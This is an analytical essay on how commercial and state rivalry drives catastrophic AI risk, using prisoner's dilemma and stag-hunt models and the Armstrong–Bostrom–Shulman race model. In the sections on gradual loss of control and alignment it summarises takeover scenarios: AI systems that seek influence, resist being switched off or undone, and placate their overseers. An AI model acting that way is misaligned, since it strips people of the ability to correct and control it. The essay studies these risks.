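# AI risk as a product of market incentives and rivalry between states: the strongest case, and how to test whether an organisation's work follows from it

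## What the account says and who holds it

The competition account of AI risk is the claim that commercial incentives and rivalry between states are major causes of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). On this account, every company that builds the most capable models (a developer) and every state that wants such models would prefer that they all went carefully, but each has reason to go fast. Nobody has to be greedy or stupid for this to happen, and replacing the head of a company would change little, because the successor would face the same rivals.

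*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers. The competition account covers both, and three routes to disaster come up most often. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends that nobody intended and the people responsible cannot stop it. The second is large-scale misuse, such as using AI to make a pathogen or attack power grids. The third is war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state which expects a rival's AI to bring decisive military superiority might attack the rival's data centres before the system is ready.

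Competition differs in kind from these harms. Grey and Segerie class it as an "amplifier", which makes every other risk more likely and more severe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, with no separate heading for competition. The competition account concerns why capable people would build or release a system that they themselves think might cause such harms.

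### Two developers and a prize

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, are each close to building a system that could do most office work. Each can go carefully, which takes safety effort (time, staff and computing power used to make a system less dangerous instead of more capable), or skip most of that effort and go fast. Arriving first is worth 10 points in contracts, investment and recruits, and arriving second is worth 2. The difference of 8 is the prize, which is what an actor gains by arriving before its rivals.

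Going fast also makes a disaster more likely, and most of the damage would fall on people who work for neither company. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Pollution is the standard example, and *Game Theory*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, notes how hard it is to make polluters pay the full cost. Alder counts only its own share of the expected loss when it decides what to do. In this example, that share is 1 point, and Birch's is the same.

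The arithmetic comes from a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their players are two countries, but the algebra works as well for companies. If both developers go carefully, each has an even chance of arriving first and can expect 6 points. If only Alder goes fast, suppose its chance rises to three in four. It can then expect 8 points, less 1 for the danger, while Birch can expect 4, less 1. If both go fast, the chances are even again and each expects 6, less 1. Alder's points come first in each cell:

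| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch goes carefully | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder goes carefully** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Alder races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Birch goes carefully, Alder does better by racing (7 against 6). If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing (5 against 3). Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each if both had gone carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this ranking of payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting alone (the "temptation"), mutual cooperation (the "reward"), mutual defection (the "punishment") and cooperating alone (the "sucker" payoff).

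Alder and Birch are now in a race, a contest in which each actor moves faster than it would if its rivals also slowed down, for instance under a rule that bound them all. Neither has gained from the extra speed, because each is as likely to arrive first as it was before. This is a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. The table leaves out the expected loss to everyone else, so its numbers would be the same whether that loss were 100 points or 10,000.

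### When restraint pays

Now raise each developer's own share of the expected loss from 1 point to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Stag hunt | Birch goes carefully | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder goes carefully** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing (2 against 0), but if Birch goes carefully, Alder now does better by going carefully too (6 against 4). This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can desert the other and catch a hare alone. Other writers call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

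Abraham and colleagues give the exact point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A and B are the values of arriving first and second, x is the chance that a careful player beats a racing one, and c is the loss each player expects for itself once anyone races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. For Alder and Birch, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.25 × 8, or 2 points.

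The remedies differ accordingly. In the prisoner's dilemma a promise is worth nothing, and an inspector is not worth much more. Suppose Alder could watch Birch's data centres day and night and knew for certain that Birch was going carefully. That is exactly the case in which racing lifts Alder from 6 points to 7. Somebody has to change the numbers. A regulator who fined any racing developer 3 points would do it, since care would then bring Alder 6 against 4, or 3 against 2. Courts could do it by making developers pay for more of the harm to others, and so could a deal that gave the runner-up a larger part of the winnings. A fine on all racers is an example of a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. Unilateral restraint, where one actor slows down while its rivals remain free to choose, earns Alder 3 points and leaves the danger where it was, because in this model a single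 racing developer brings on the whole risk. (Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among the model's limits. If two racers are more dangerous than one, restraint by one of them does some good.)

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can also sustain cooperation if they expect to keep meeting, because each can threaten to race ever after if the other races once. But Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game. In their repeated version, caution is easier to sustain while the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is low. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is about when people would most want it to work.

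In the stag hunt, cooperation doesn't require a fine. Alder wants to go carefully as long as Birch does, so it only needs confidence that Birch will. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can supply that confidence. With the numbers above, Alder breaks even if it gives Birch a 50% chance of going carefully. In general, this break-even probability is 2 divided by Alder's own expected loss, so if that loss were 20 points, a 10% chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about states: the more both sides stand to lose from a race, the less perfect the verification has to be. But if the expected loss were 2.1 points, the game would still technically be a stag hunt, and Alder would have to be about 95% sure of Birch. Showing that a race is a stag hunt therefore does not, by itself, show that cooperation is near.

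### Which game is it?

The dispute is mostly about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that acceleration beats restraint whatever competitors do, because the first to arrive may capture the whole market and a developer that holds back while others advance becomes obsolete. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns a payoff of 3 to a state that races while its rival abstains and 5 to each state if both abstain, which makes the game a stag hunt.

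Those payoffs are assumed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, improves on them by calculating how likely disaster must be to change the game. It assumes that the two sides are evenly matched, that the winner gains as much as the loser loses, and that the winner may lose control of its AI, which would ruin both. If that ruin is only as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of ruin passes 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if ruin is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

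All this assumes that decision-makers count the full loss from a disaster. That is reasonable for extinction, since executives and ministers would die with everyone else. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe with survivors, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns. The larger the externality, the smaller the developer's own share of the loss, and the more the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, players act on the risk they perceive, so a campaign that only changed leaders' beliefs about the danger could, in principle, change which game they are playing.

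The fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that going fast is their best move, even on purely selfish grounds. Grace (2026) draws this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She compares the developers to rival cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but racing may be a mistake even for the city that wins.

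### Where the idea came from

The reasoning is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the scenario that Garrett Hardin took from the nineteenth-century political economist William Foster Lloyd and made famous in *Science* in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen share a pasture. Each pockets the whole income from an extra cow and bears a fraction of the damage, so they go on adding cows until the grass is gone. The prisoner's dilemma itself dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. (Abraham and colleagues published their AGI model at the same institution.)

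Economists have studied patent races, which, unlike grazing on a shared pasture, have a finish line. Several firms spend money on the same invention, and the first to secure the patent takes the reward. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI, still cites that literature. Patent races lack a danger to bystanders, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added in a 2016 paper. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits that paper as the first formal model of a race to the bottom towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Later authors, including Katzke and Futerman, moved the academic discussion towards the trust dilemma.

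The idea spread outside academic journals through "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He used Moloch, an ancient god who stands for the inhumanity of modern civilisation in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for competition that nobody controls. He argued that when competition is intense enough, those who sacrifice some other good for an advantage prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without the good they sacrificed. His fourteen examples include arms races and cancer. He thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination restrain this process, but he feared that technology would weaken several of these restraints.

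One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that the essay is too pessimistic because it treats people as wholly selfish. If they are only 95% selfish, it argues, niceness can win. The objection also applies to the tables above, because points stand for whatever a player cares about. A developer whose staff care what happens to strangers has more to lose than its financial accounts show, and may be in a stag hunt without knowing it.

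### Who holds it now

Campaigners such as the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, hold this account. So does the social theorist Daniel Schmachtenberger, who extends it to most of the world's large crises. AI developers now state it too. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development, a step he thought was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing the work.

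Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The games differ in whether a developer would still race if it knew its rivals had stopped, and neither Altman's remark nor the developers' fear of slowing alone shows whether it would.

Some people accept much of this reasoning and conclude that their own side should hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" because the incentive to break out of one would be too great. He wanted the United States to develop advanced AI first. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accuses Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of stressing safety at home while encouraging talk of an arms race abroad by arguing for export controls that would slow China.

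The competition account supports both treaties and haste, so it needs careful handling. It also deserves to be steelmanned, which means stating it in the form that is hardest to refute, in terms its holders would accept. This requires dropping claims it doesn't need, such as that executives are greedy or that competition is the only cause of danger. Organisations that hold the account also have, or should have, a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which their interventions (a lawsuit, a bill, a research programme) lead to the result they want.

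Whether the account is sound and whether a given organisation's work follows from it are separate questions. An organisation can be right about the cause of the risk and still spend its money on work that doesn't address it. For example, it might describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma but devote itself to persuading a single developer to hold back, which should fail if the diagnosis is correct.

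## What it means to call competition a cause

Someone who says that competition causes AI risk may mean that it is the only cause, that there would be no risk without it, that removing it would greatly lower the risk, or that it makes an existing danger worse. It is easy to argue for the weakest of these claims and then act on the strongest. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist view offers a way to separate them. It holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, in the right way and with everything else held fixed, would change the second. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Woodward (2015) defends the view as a contribution to method, so people can use it without first settling what causation ultimately is.

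The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that a change must meet to count as made "in the right way". It must take full control of the cause. It must affect the outcome only through that cause, unlike a trial in which patients recover because they were given a pill rather than because of the drug in it. It must not itself result from anything that affects the outcome by another route. And it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

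Most real ways of ending competition in AI would break these conditions. If a government merged every developer into one company, competition would end, but that company would also hold enormous power. If an accident scared everyone into slowing down, the fear would probably have increased safety effort even if competition had continued. No one could tell in either case how much of the change in risk came from the end of competition.

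We can isolate the effect of competition more cleanly in the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers. Arriving first was worth 10 points and arriving second 2. If each were worth 6 instead, the total would be the same, but arriving first would bring no advantage. Alder would get 6 points for care and 5 for racing if Birch were careful, and 5 either way if Birch raced, so it would never gain by racing. From here on, "removing competition" means a change of this kind, in which every company and state comes to see that it gains nothing by arriving before the others, while the technology, the people and their other aims stay the same.

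It makes sense to ask what would happen without competition, although nobody can bring that about. The moon causes the tides, even though nobody can change its pull without disturbing the tides in some other way, and Newtonian physics shows what would happen if that pull were different. AI has no comparable theory, so people have to work out the effect of removing competition by using models with assumed payoffs and imperfect comparisons, which give only rough answers.

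### Four claims

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with competition as it is now.

| Competition is ... | If it went and all else stayed the same ... | Risk falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| **the sole cause** | the risk would vanish, and no other change could have lowered it | 0% |
| **a necessary cause** | the risk would vanish, though other changes might have lowered it too | 0% |
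| **a major cause** | most of the risk would go | 5%, for example |
| **an amplifier** | some of the risk would go and some would stay | anything between 0% and 20% |

Competition would be both a major cause and an amplifier if the risk fell to 5%, but only an amplifier if it fell to 19%. "Most" can mean at least half.

### Four cases

Even if Alder had no rivals and no army wanted its system, it could still cause a catastrophe. Its founders might believe they were close to curing every disease and not want to wait. They might overestimate how well they understood what they had built, switch it on and lose control of it. Competition is therefore not a necessary cause of catastrophe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he is sure that a single actor could cover the Earth with factories that build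 more factories, but he thinks this outcome is more likely with several actors, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. Competition could still be a major cause, depending on how often a monopolist would make Alder's mistake compared with a developer in a race.

Now suppose Alder and Birch sell chess programs. However fiercely they compete, skipping tests and releasing faulty software, the worst result is that somebody loses a game. The risk of catastrophe disappears when the technology changes, even though the competition stays the same, which is a second reason to reject the idea of a sole cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when causes interact instead of simply adding up, the effect of one depends on the values of the others. A fierce race is therefore not evidence of danger by itself, and the argument also needs a premise about how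 hard the technology is to make safe.

Some races exist only because people believe in them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The stag hunt works the same way. Alder and Birch would both rather go carefully, but a false rumour that Birch has begun to race makes racing Alder's best move, by 2 points to 0, and Birch then has to follow. (Some critics say the race between the United States and China is mostly talk of this sort.) Now suppose Birch gave up years ago and Alder hasn't heard. Telling Alder the truth might change its behaviour a great deal, even though removing Birch would change nothing. An intervention on competition therefore has to change what people think they would gain by arriving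 first, whether or not they are right.

The remaining case is a race between careful developers, in which everyone at Alder and Birch takes the danger seriously. If they care enough about strangers, they may be in a stag hunt and avoid a race altogether. If they go further and refuse to cut safety effort whatever their rivals do, competition has no effect on their choices, but it can still affect which companies survive. Investors and customers may move to a third developer, Cedar, which is willing to cut safety effort. In a few years Cedar could be building the most capable systems, although nobody at Alder or Birch has changed their mind. Competition can therefore raise the risk either by changing developers' decisions or by changing which developers stay in business.

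### Why "major cause" is the claim to defend

"Major cause" is the strongest description of competition's role that is consistent with all four cases. "Amplifier" is safer but too weak to act on, because a donor could accept it and reasonably spend all their money on something else. If competition is a major cause, reducing it is worth a great deal of money and effort, even if other things are worth as much. For example, removing competition might reduce the risk from 20% to 5%, and so might a breakthrough in safety research. There is no point in asking whether competition or the lack of a breakthrough is more to blame, since their shares depend on which we remove first.

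The claim that competition is a "major cause" of AI risk has to be about its net effect, because competition may also make AI safer. Customers tend to leave a company whose product misbehaves, and Critch cites policy research on races to the top. A cause can even have opposing effects that cancel exactly, so that changing it makes no difference overall.

The other complication is back-up causes. Geneticists sometimes switch off a gene and find that the trait it produces remains because a second, previously inactive gene has taken over. They discover this by keeping the second gene inactive while they vary the first. Commercial competition and rivalry between states might work the same way. If companies stopped competing, governments might keep AI development moving just as fast, and someone who studied only companies would wrongly conclude that competition hardly mattered. The case for competition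 as a cause is therefore strongest when it covers both and rests on what would happen if both were removed together.

### Haste, and the gradual loss of control

Competition can lead to catastrophe in two ways. A developer in a hurry can skimp on safety and release a dangerous system. Even without a reckless release, companies and governments can hand over decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back.

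Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave an early version of this argument. He argued that machine learning would make people far better at getting what they can measure, and that the things they can't measure would suffer in a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Training might also produce systems that seek influence. He doubted the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Neither problem strictly requires competition, since a monopolist can also pursue the wrong statistic. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangerous world is one where very few humans understand the most important domains. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a world would be hard to reverse because AI systems would by then be doing almost all the work and wouldn't want the change undone.

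*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives competition a central role in its version of the case. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. Labour has received about 60% of America's national income for over a century. A government that relies on taxes from workers has to keep them educated and fairly content. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it wouldn't have to, and it would have less reason to care how workers vote.

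Competition can lead humans to lose control to AI even if nobody wants that outcome. A firm whose managers check every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, so it loses business. Managers who resist lose their jobs to those who don't. People might use the state to protect their position, but companies that have grown rich on AI can spend money to change the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from humans living comfortably with little say to humans struggling to feed themselves because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

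Critch tells a similar story. Software that assists managers gets so good that it replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm. Eventually not even the companies' boards can tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them quiet. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen. Critch then changes the details but reaches the same ending. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or decline. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. If he is right, fixing one company would achieve little, because another would take over its part.

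He finds the same pattern in war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each threatens total retaliation. One system malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another, people see the machine's warning and retaliate because those are their orders. Everyone dies in both versions, so leaving the launch to a person doesn't help much when rivalry has already led the countries to order retaliation in advance.

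The factory story may really be about badly made AI rather than competition, since AI systems that did what their owners wanted would presumably not let them suffocate. One answer is that the boards themselves would tell the systems to stop consulting them, because meetings slow a company down, and that each such step would lose a little of what the boards cared about. If every handover preserved 99.99% of it, a million handovers would preserve practically nothing, assuming that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. The disagreement depends mainly on how much keeping people in charge would slow a company's growth. Plenty of companies could do it and survive if they lost a tiny fraction of their growth, but hardly any could if they lost half.

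Jedlička objects that in scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies contain people who organise, strike and vote, so he expects reversals and open conflict. He is surely right that a smooth slide is unlikely. Opposition makes the path harder to predict, but it can lose, and conflict over AI might itself be dangerous, so his argument doesn't show that the path ends well.

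Removing competition wouldn't remove this risk entirely. A single world government with AI workers and AI soldiers would need its citizens no more than a hundred competing governments would need theirs. But it could keep people in charge even if that made it less efficient, while governments in fierce competition might not be able to.

### Other explanations of the danger

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it want. Some researchers think it is so difficult that nobody will manage it at any realistic speed, with or without rivals. Suppose that competition leaves five years for safety work and that there would be fifteen without it. Removing competition then averts a catastrophe only if the problem takes between five and fifteen years to solve. Developers would succeed despite competition if it took less time, as with the chess programs, and would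 fail even without competition if it took more, as these researchers expect.

A person who puts 80% on less than five years, 15% on five to fifteen and 5% on longer should think that removing competition cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. A pessimist who puts 5%, 5% and 90% on the same ranges should expect the risk to fall only from 95% to 90%, which means that competition barely amplifies it.

The most serious rival to the competition account is the view that alignment would not be solved in time at any realistic speed of AI development, and nobody knows how long alignment will take. But a pessimist has to concede that "any realistic speed" usually means any speed that companies and governments would tolerate, and that they tolerate so little delay partly because they fear one another. If alignment needs fifty years, the remedy is a halt lasting decades, and competition is a major obstacle to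 that.

A second explanation is that developers believe AI will transform the world and want to be the people who bring that about. The historian Alex Roland, in a book that Jedlička discusses, says that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, the founders of AI companies would have pursued AI even without rivals. That is plausible for the early years of any technology, when there are few rivals to fear. Ambition also explains why someone enters a race that a person motivated only by profit would avoid.

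A developer that wants to be first is competing for a prize, even if the prize is glory, and so is one that believes it must arrive before somebody less responsible. Only the wish to see the technology built soon, by anyone, is independent of rivals. One could distinguish these motives by asking whether a developer would slow down if it knew the others were slowing too. Even if ambition is to blame, competition favours ambitious developers because it drives patient ones out of business.

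Someone who wants to misuse AI to start a pandemic needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, whether or not its maker had competitors. Most of the intent to misuse AI comes from outside the industry, and a treaty between developers would not remove it. Still, competition affects how many such models exist, how early they appear and how much they are tested first. A monopolist could hold back a dangerous system for another year without losing customers to a rival. But the people who run the monopoly might misuse the system themselves, so ending competition could reduce the danger from outsiders while increasing the danger from the developer.

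### One cause for everything

The broadest version of the competition account comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who applies it to nuclear war and ecological collapse as well as to AI. He and others use the word "metacrisis" for the idea that today's major dangers have the same underlying causes. In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, he traces all human-caused catastrophic risks to two "generator functions". One is win-lose rivalry combined with technology whose power grows exponentially. The other is the replacement of living systems that repair themselves with built ones that can't.

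In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger compares human technology with the evolution of lions and gazelles. Faster lions eat the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and neither species gets far ahead. But human tools improve much faster than anything they are used on can adapt, as if lions became a thousand times faster in a generation, ate every gazelle and then starved. He concludes that if we solve one risk, another will soon follow. Rutt suggests getting money out of politics and making companies pay for the harm they do to others. Schmachtenberger thinks this can't work, because whoever profits from the harm will use the profits to influence the law.

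In *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, Jonah Wilberg compares this theory with research on AI governance and picks out three dynamics: perverse incentives, which reward behaviour that harms everyone in the long run; races, in which everyone must chase the same narrow measure; and evolutionary selection, which eliminates those who don't compete. The competition account already includes all three, as the externality, the race between Alder and Birch, and the rise of Cedar. Schmachtenberger mainly adds a claim about where they lead. He sees two bad attractors, or states towards which a system tends to move. In the first, nobody coordinates and disasters cascade. In the second, a central power prevents disaster by watching and controlling everyone. According to the P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the cure for each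 pushes the world towards the other.

He therefore looks for a "third attractor", a society that solves its coordination problems without a tyrant. His examples include Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. Wilberg thinks that AI governance has concentrated on avoiding chaos, and that giving equal attention to tyranny would lead to more work on, for instance, AI-assisted coups and AI that helps large groups of people deliberate. This is useful advice, and it applies to the narrower account too. Anyone who proposes to end a race by putting one body in charge should consider the risk of tyranny as well as the risks of the race.

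It is much harder to say what evidence could show that the metacrisis is real. An intervention needs something to hold fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl says that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Philosophers dispute this, because one can at least imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of physics to calculate what would follow. But nobody has such laws for a civilisation without rivalry, in which nation states, private companies and probably most of human psychology would also be different.

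The wording makes the claim even harder to test. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* softens "all" risks to "almost all" and adds further generator functions, including short-term decision-making and broken feedback loops. Because the list can grow, one can match some item to any disaster. Other writers trace the same crises to different causes. The candidates in Wilberg's *Metacrisis* include liberalism, failures of education, dependence on fossil fuels and a "global intimacy disorder", and it is hard to think of an observation that would favour one over the others.

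Some parts of the theory can be tested separately. If rivalry makes it impossible to solve such problems one by one, there should be no lasting successes, yet rival states agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals and stayed rivals. Schmachtenberger could reply that substitutes were cheap, or that a civilisation can solve several such problems and still fail in the end. The first reply is good, and it narrows the theory to a claim about when solutions are cheap enough for rivals to cooperate. No evidence could refute the second, because he gives no date by which the failure should happen.

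### The account in its strongest form

The competition account is easier to defend because it is narrower. It concerns only AI, allows for other causes, and does not imply that ending competition would be enough. The version that is hardest to refute is as follows.

1. Developers and states expect to gain a great deal by arriving before their rivals, and they expect their rivals to keep going.
2. They would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe.
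3. Making advanced AI safe, and keeping people in charge of what it does, costs time and money that could go into moving faster.
4. They therefore take less care, and hand over more decisions, than they would if they gained nothing by arriving first.
5. Those who hold back alone tend to lose customers, investment or power to those who don't, so the less careful come to control more of the technology.
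6. The extra care would often make the difference between safety and catastrophe. (Pessimists about alignment deny this, and so does anyone who thinks alignment is easy.)
7. Without competition, no other motive would produce most of the same haste. (Those who put the danger down to ambition deny this.)
8. So if competition went and everything else stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe from AI would fall by at least half.

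## Why commercial competition could make AI more dangerous

The argument that competition leads companies to make AI more dangerous rests on four premises: companies profit from being first, safety work slows them down, most of the harm falls on others, and buyers can't see the risk of catastrophe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make most of the case for these premises in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and raise many of the best objections. They assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that people who expect companies to behave this way can help bring it about.

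### Arriving first pays

The first company to build something can patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, see which products people want, and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business researchers think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues concede that arriving first may bring little advantage in AI, in which case companies would have less reason to skimp on safety.

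Sales figures seem to support the objection. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied two marketplaces where businesses buy access to AI models, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and such a short lead isn't worth much. None of the ten most popular models there in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

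But the same figures give a developer a reason not to slow down. If customers move on this quickly, a developer that pauses for six months could lose most of them. Most businesses that used several models still gave more than 90% of their use to one, so a developer that stops being a customer's first choice loses nearly all of that customer's business. Askell and colleagues call this kind of contest, which has no finish line, a perpetual race. Companies in it have most reason to hurry when the gap between them is small.

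The sales figures are evidence mainly against a single, decisive win. People who expect one think it would happen through a different mechanism, with AI speeding up AI research so much that a short lead widens instead of closing. Sales in 2025 can't show whether that will happen.

### Safety effort costs speed

A company needs staff, money and chips to test a system, choose its training data carefully and research how to make it reliable, and it could use them to build a more capable model instead. Being careful can also mean releasing a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a low top speed, or refusing to build a product at all, such as a facial recognition system.

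Much safety work also makes the product better. A model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts is easier to sell, so developers would probably pay to fix most everyday failures anyway. The commercial incentive is probably much weaker for dangers that no customer has encountered, such as a model that resists being switched off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which proposes compulsory insurance for developers, argues that they particularly neglect catastrophic risks and sums up their attitude as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

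Some research helps with both sales and safety. For example, a method for getting a model to do what its owner wants is useful to customers and may also help prevent a loss of control. But a developer that cares only about profit will stop spending on safety when spending more no longer raises sales, and the model could still be capable of causing a catastrophe at that point.

### Most of the harm falls on others

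In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers' demand for good brakes also protects pedestrians, but only because both need the same thing. But a customer for facial recognition may want to use it in ways that harm others, such as watching political opponents. This is partly why Microsoft asked governments to regulate the technology, since a company that isn't liable for misuse may lose money on safeguards.

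A catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else, which gives it some reason for care, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which disaster strikes all players equally, and finds that the size of the disaster doesn't deter anyone. Suppose a developer, Alder, can release a dangerous system now or let its rival, Birch, release an equally dangerous one next month. Alder faces the same danger either way, so only the prize for releasing first affects its decision.

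This holds only if the danger is the same no matter who goes first or when. If waiting a month would let either developer find a serious fault, it would make Alder safer, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

### Buyers cannot see catastrophic risk

In the standard economics of product safety, buyers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it or refuse to buy it, so companies have good reason to be careful. Buyers of AI usually know much less about the danger. Even experts struggle to explain why a neural network (the kind of program behind current AI models) gives a particular answer, and a developer may be wrong about the safety of its own product.

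Reputation can partly make up for this. Airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane, but they hear about crashes. Businesses that buy AI can also run their own tests, and many will pay more for a model that rarely fails. But reputation depends on a track record. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.01% chance. After ten years, the first developer's record still has a 90% chance of being as clean as the second's.

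Buyers could learn more about the risk from outside tests and reports of near misses. But even a hospital that knew the exact risk would have little selfish reason to pay for a safer model, because it would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a global catastrophe. Better information can't remove this externality, which applies to buyers as well as developers.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several of these premises. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

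Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose a team trims its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more care when μ is large, because differences in ability then have more effect on who wins, and cutting corners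 has less.

The teams might instead know only their own abilities, or everyone's. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No abilities known | Only own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

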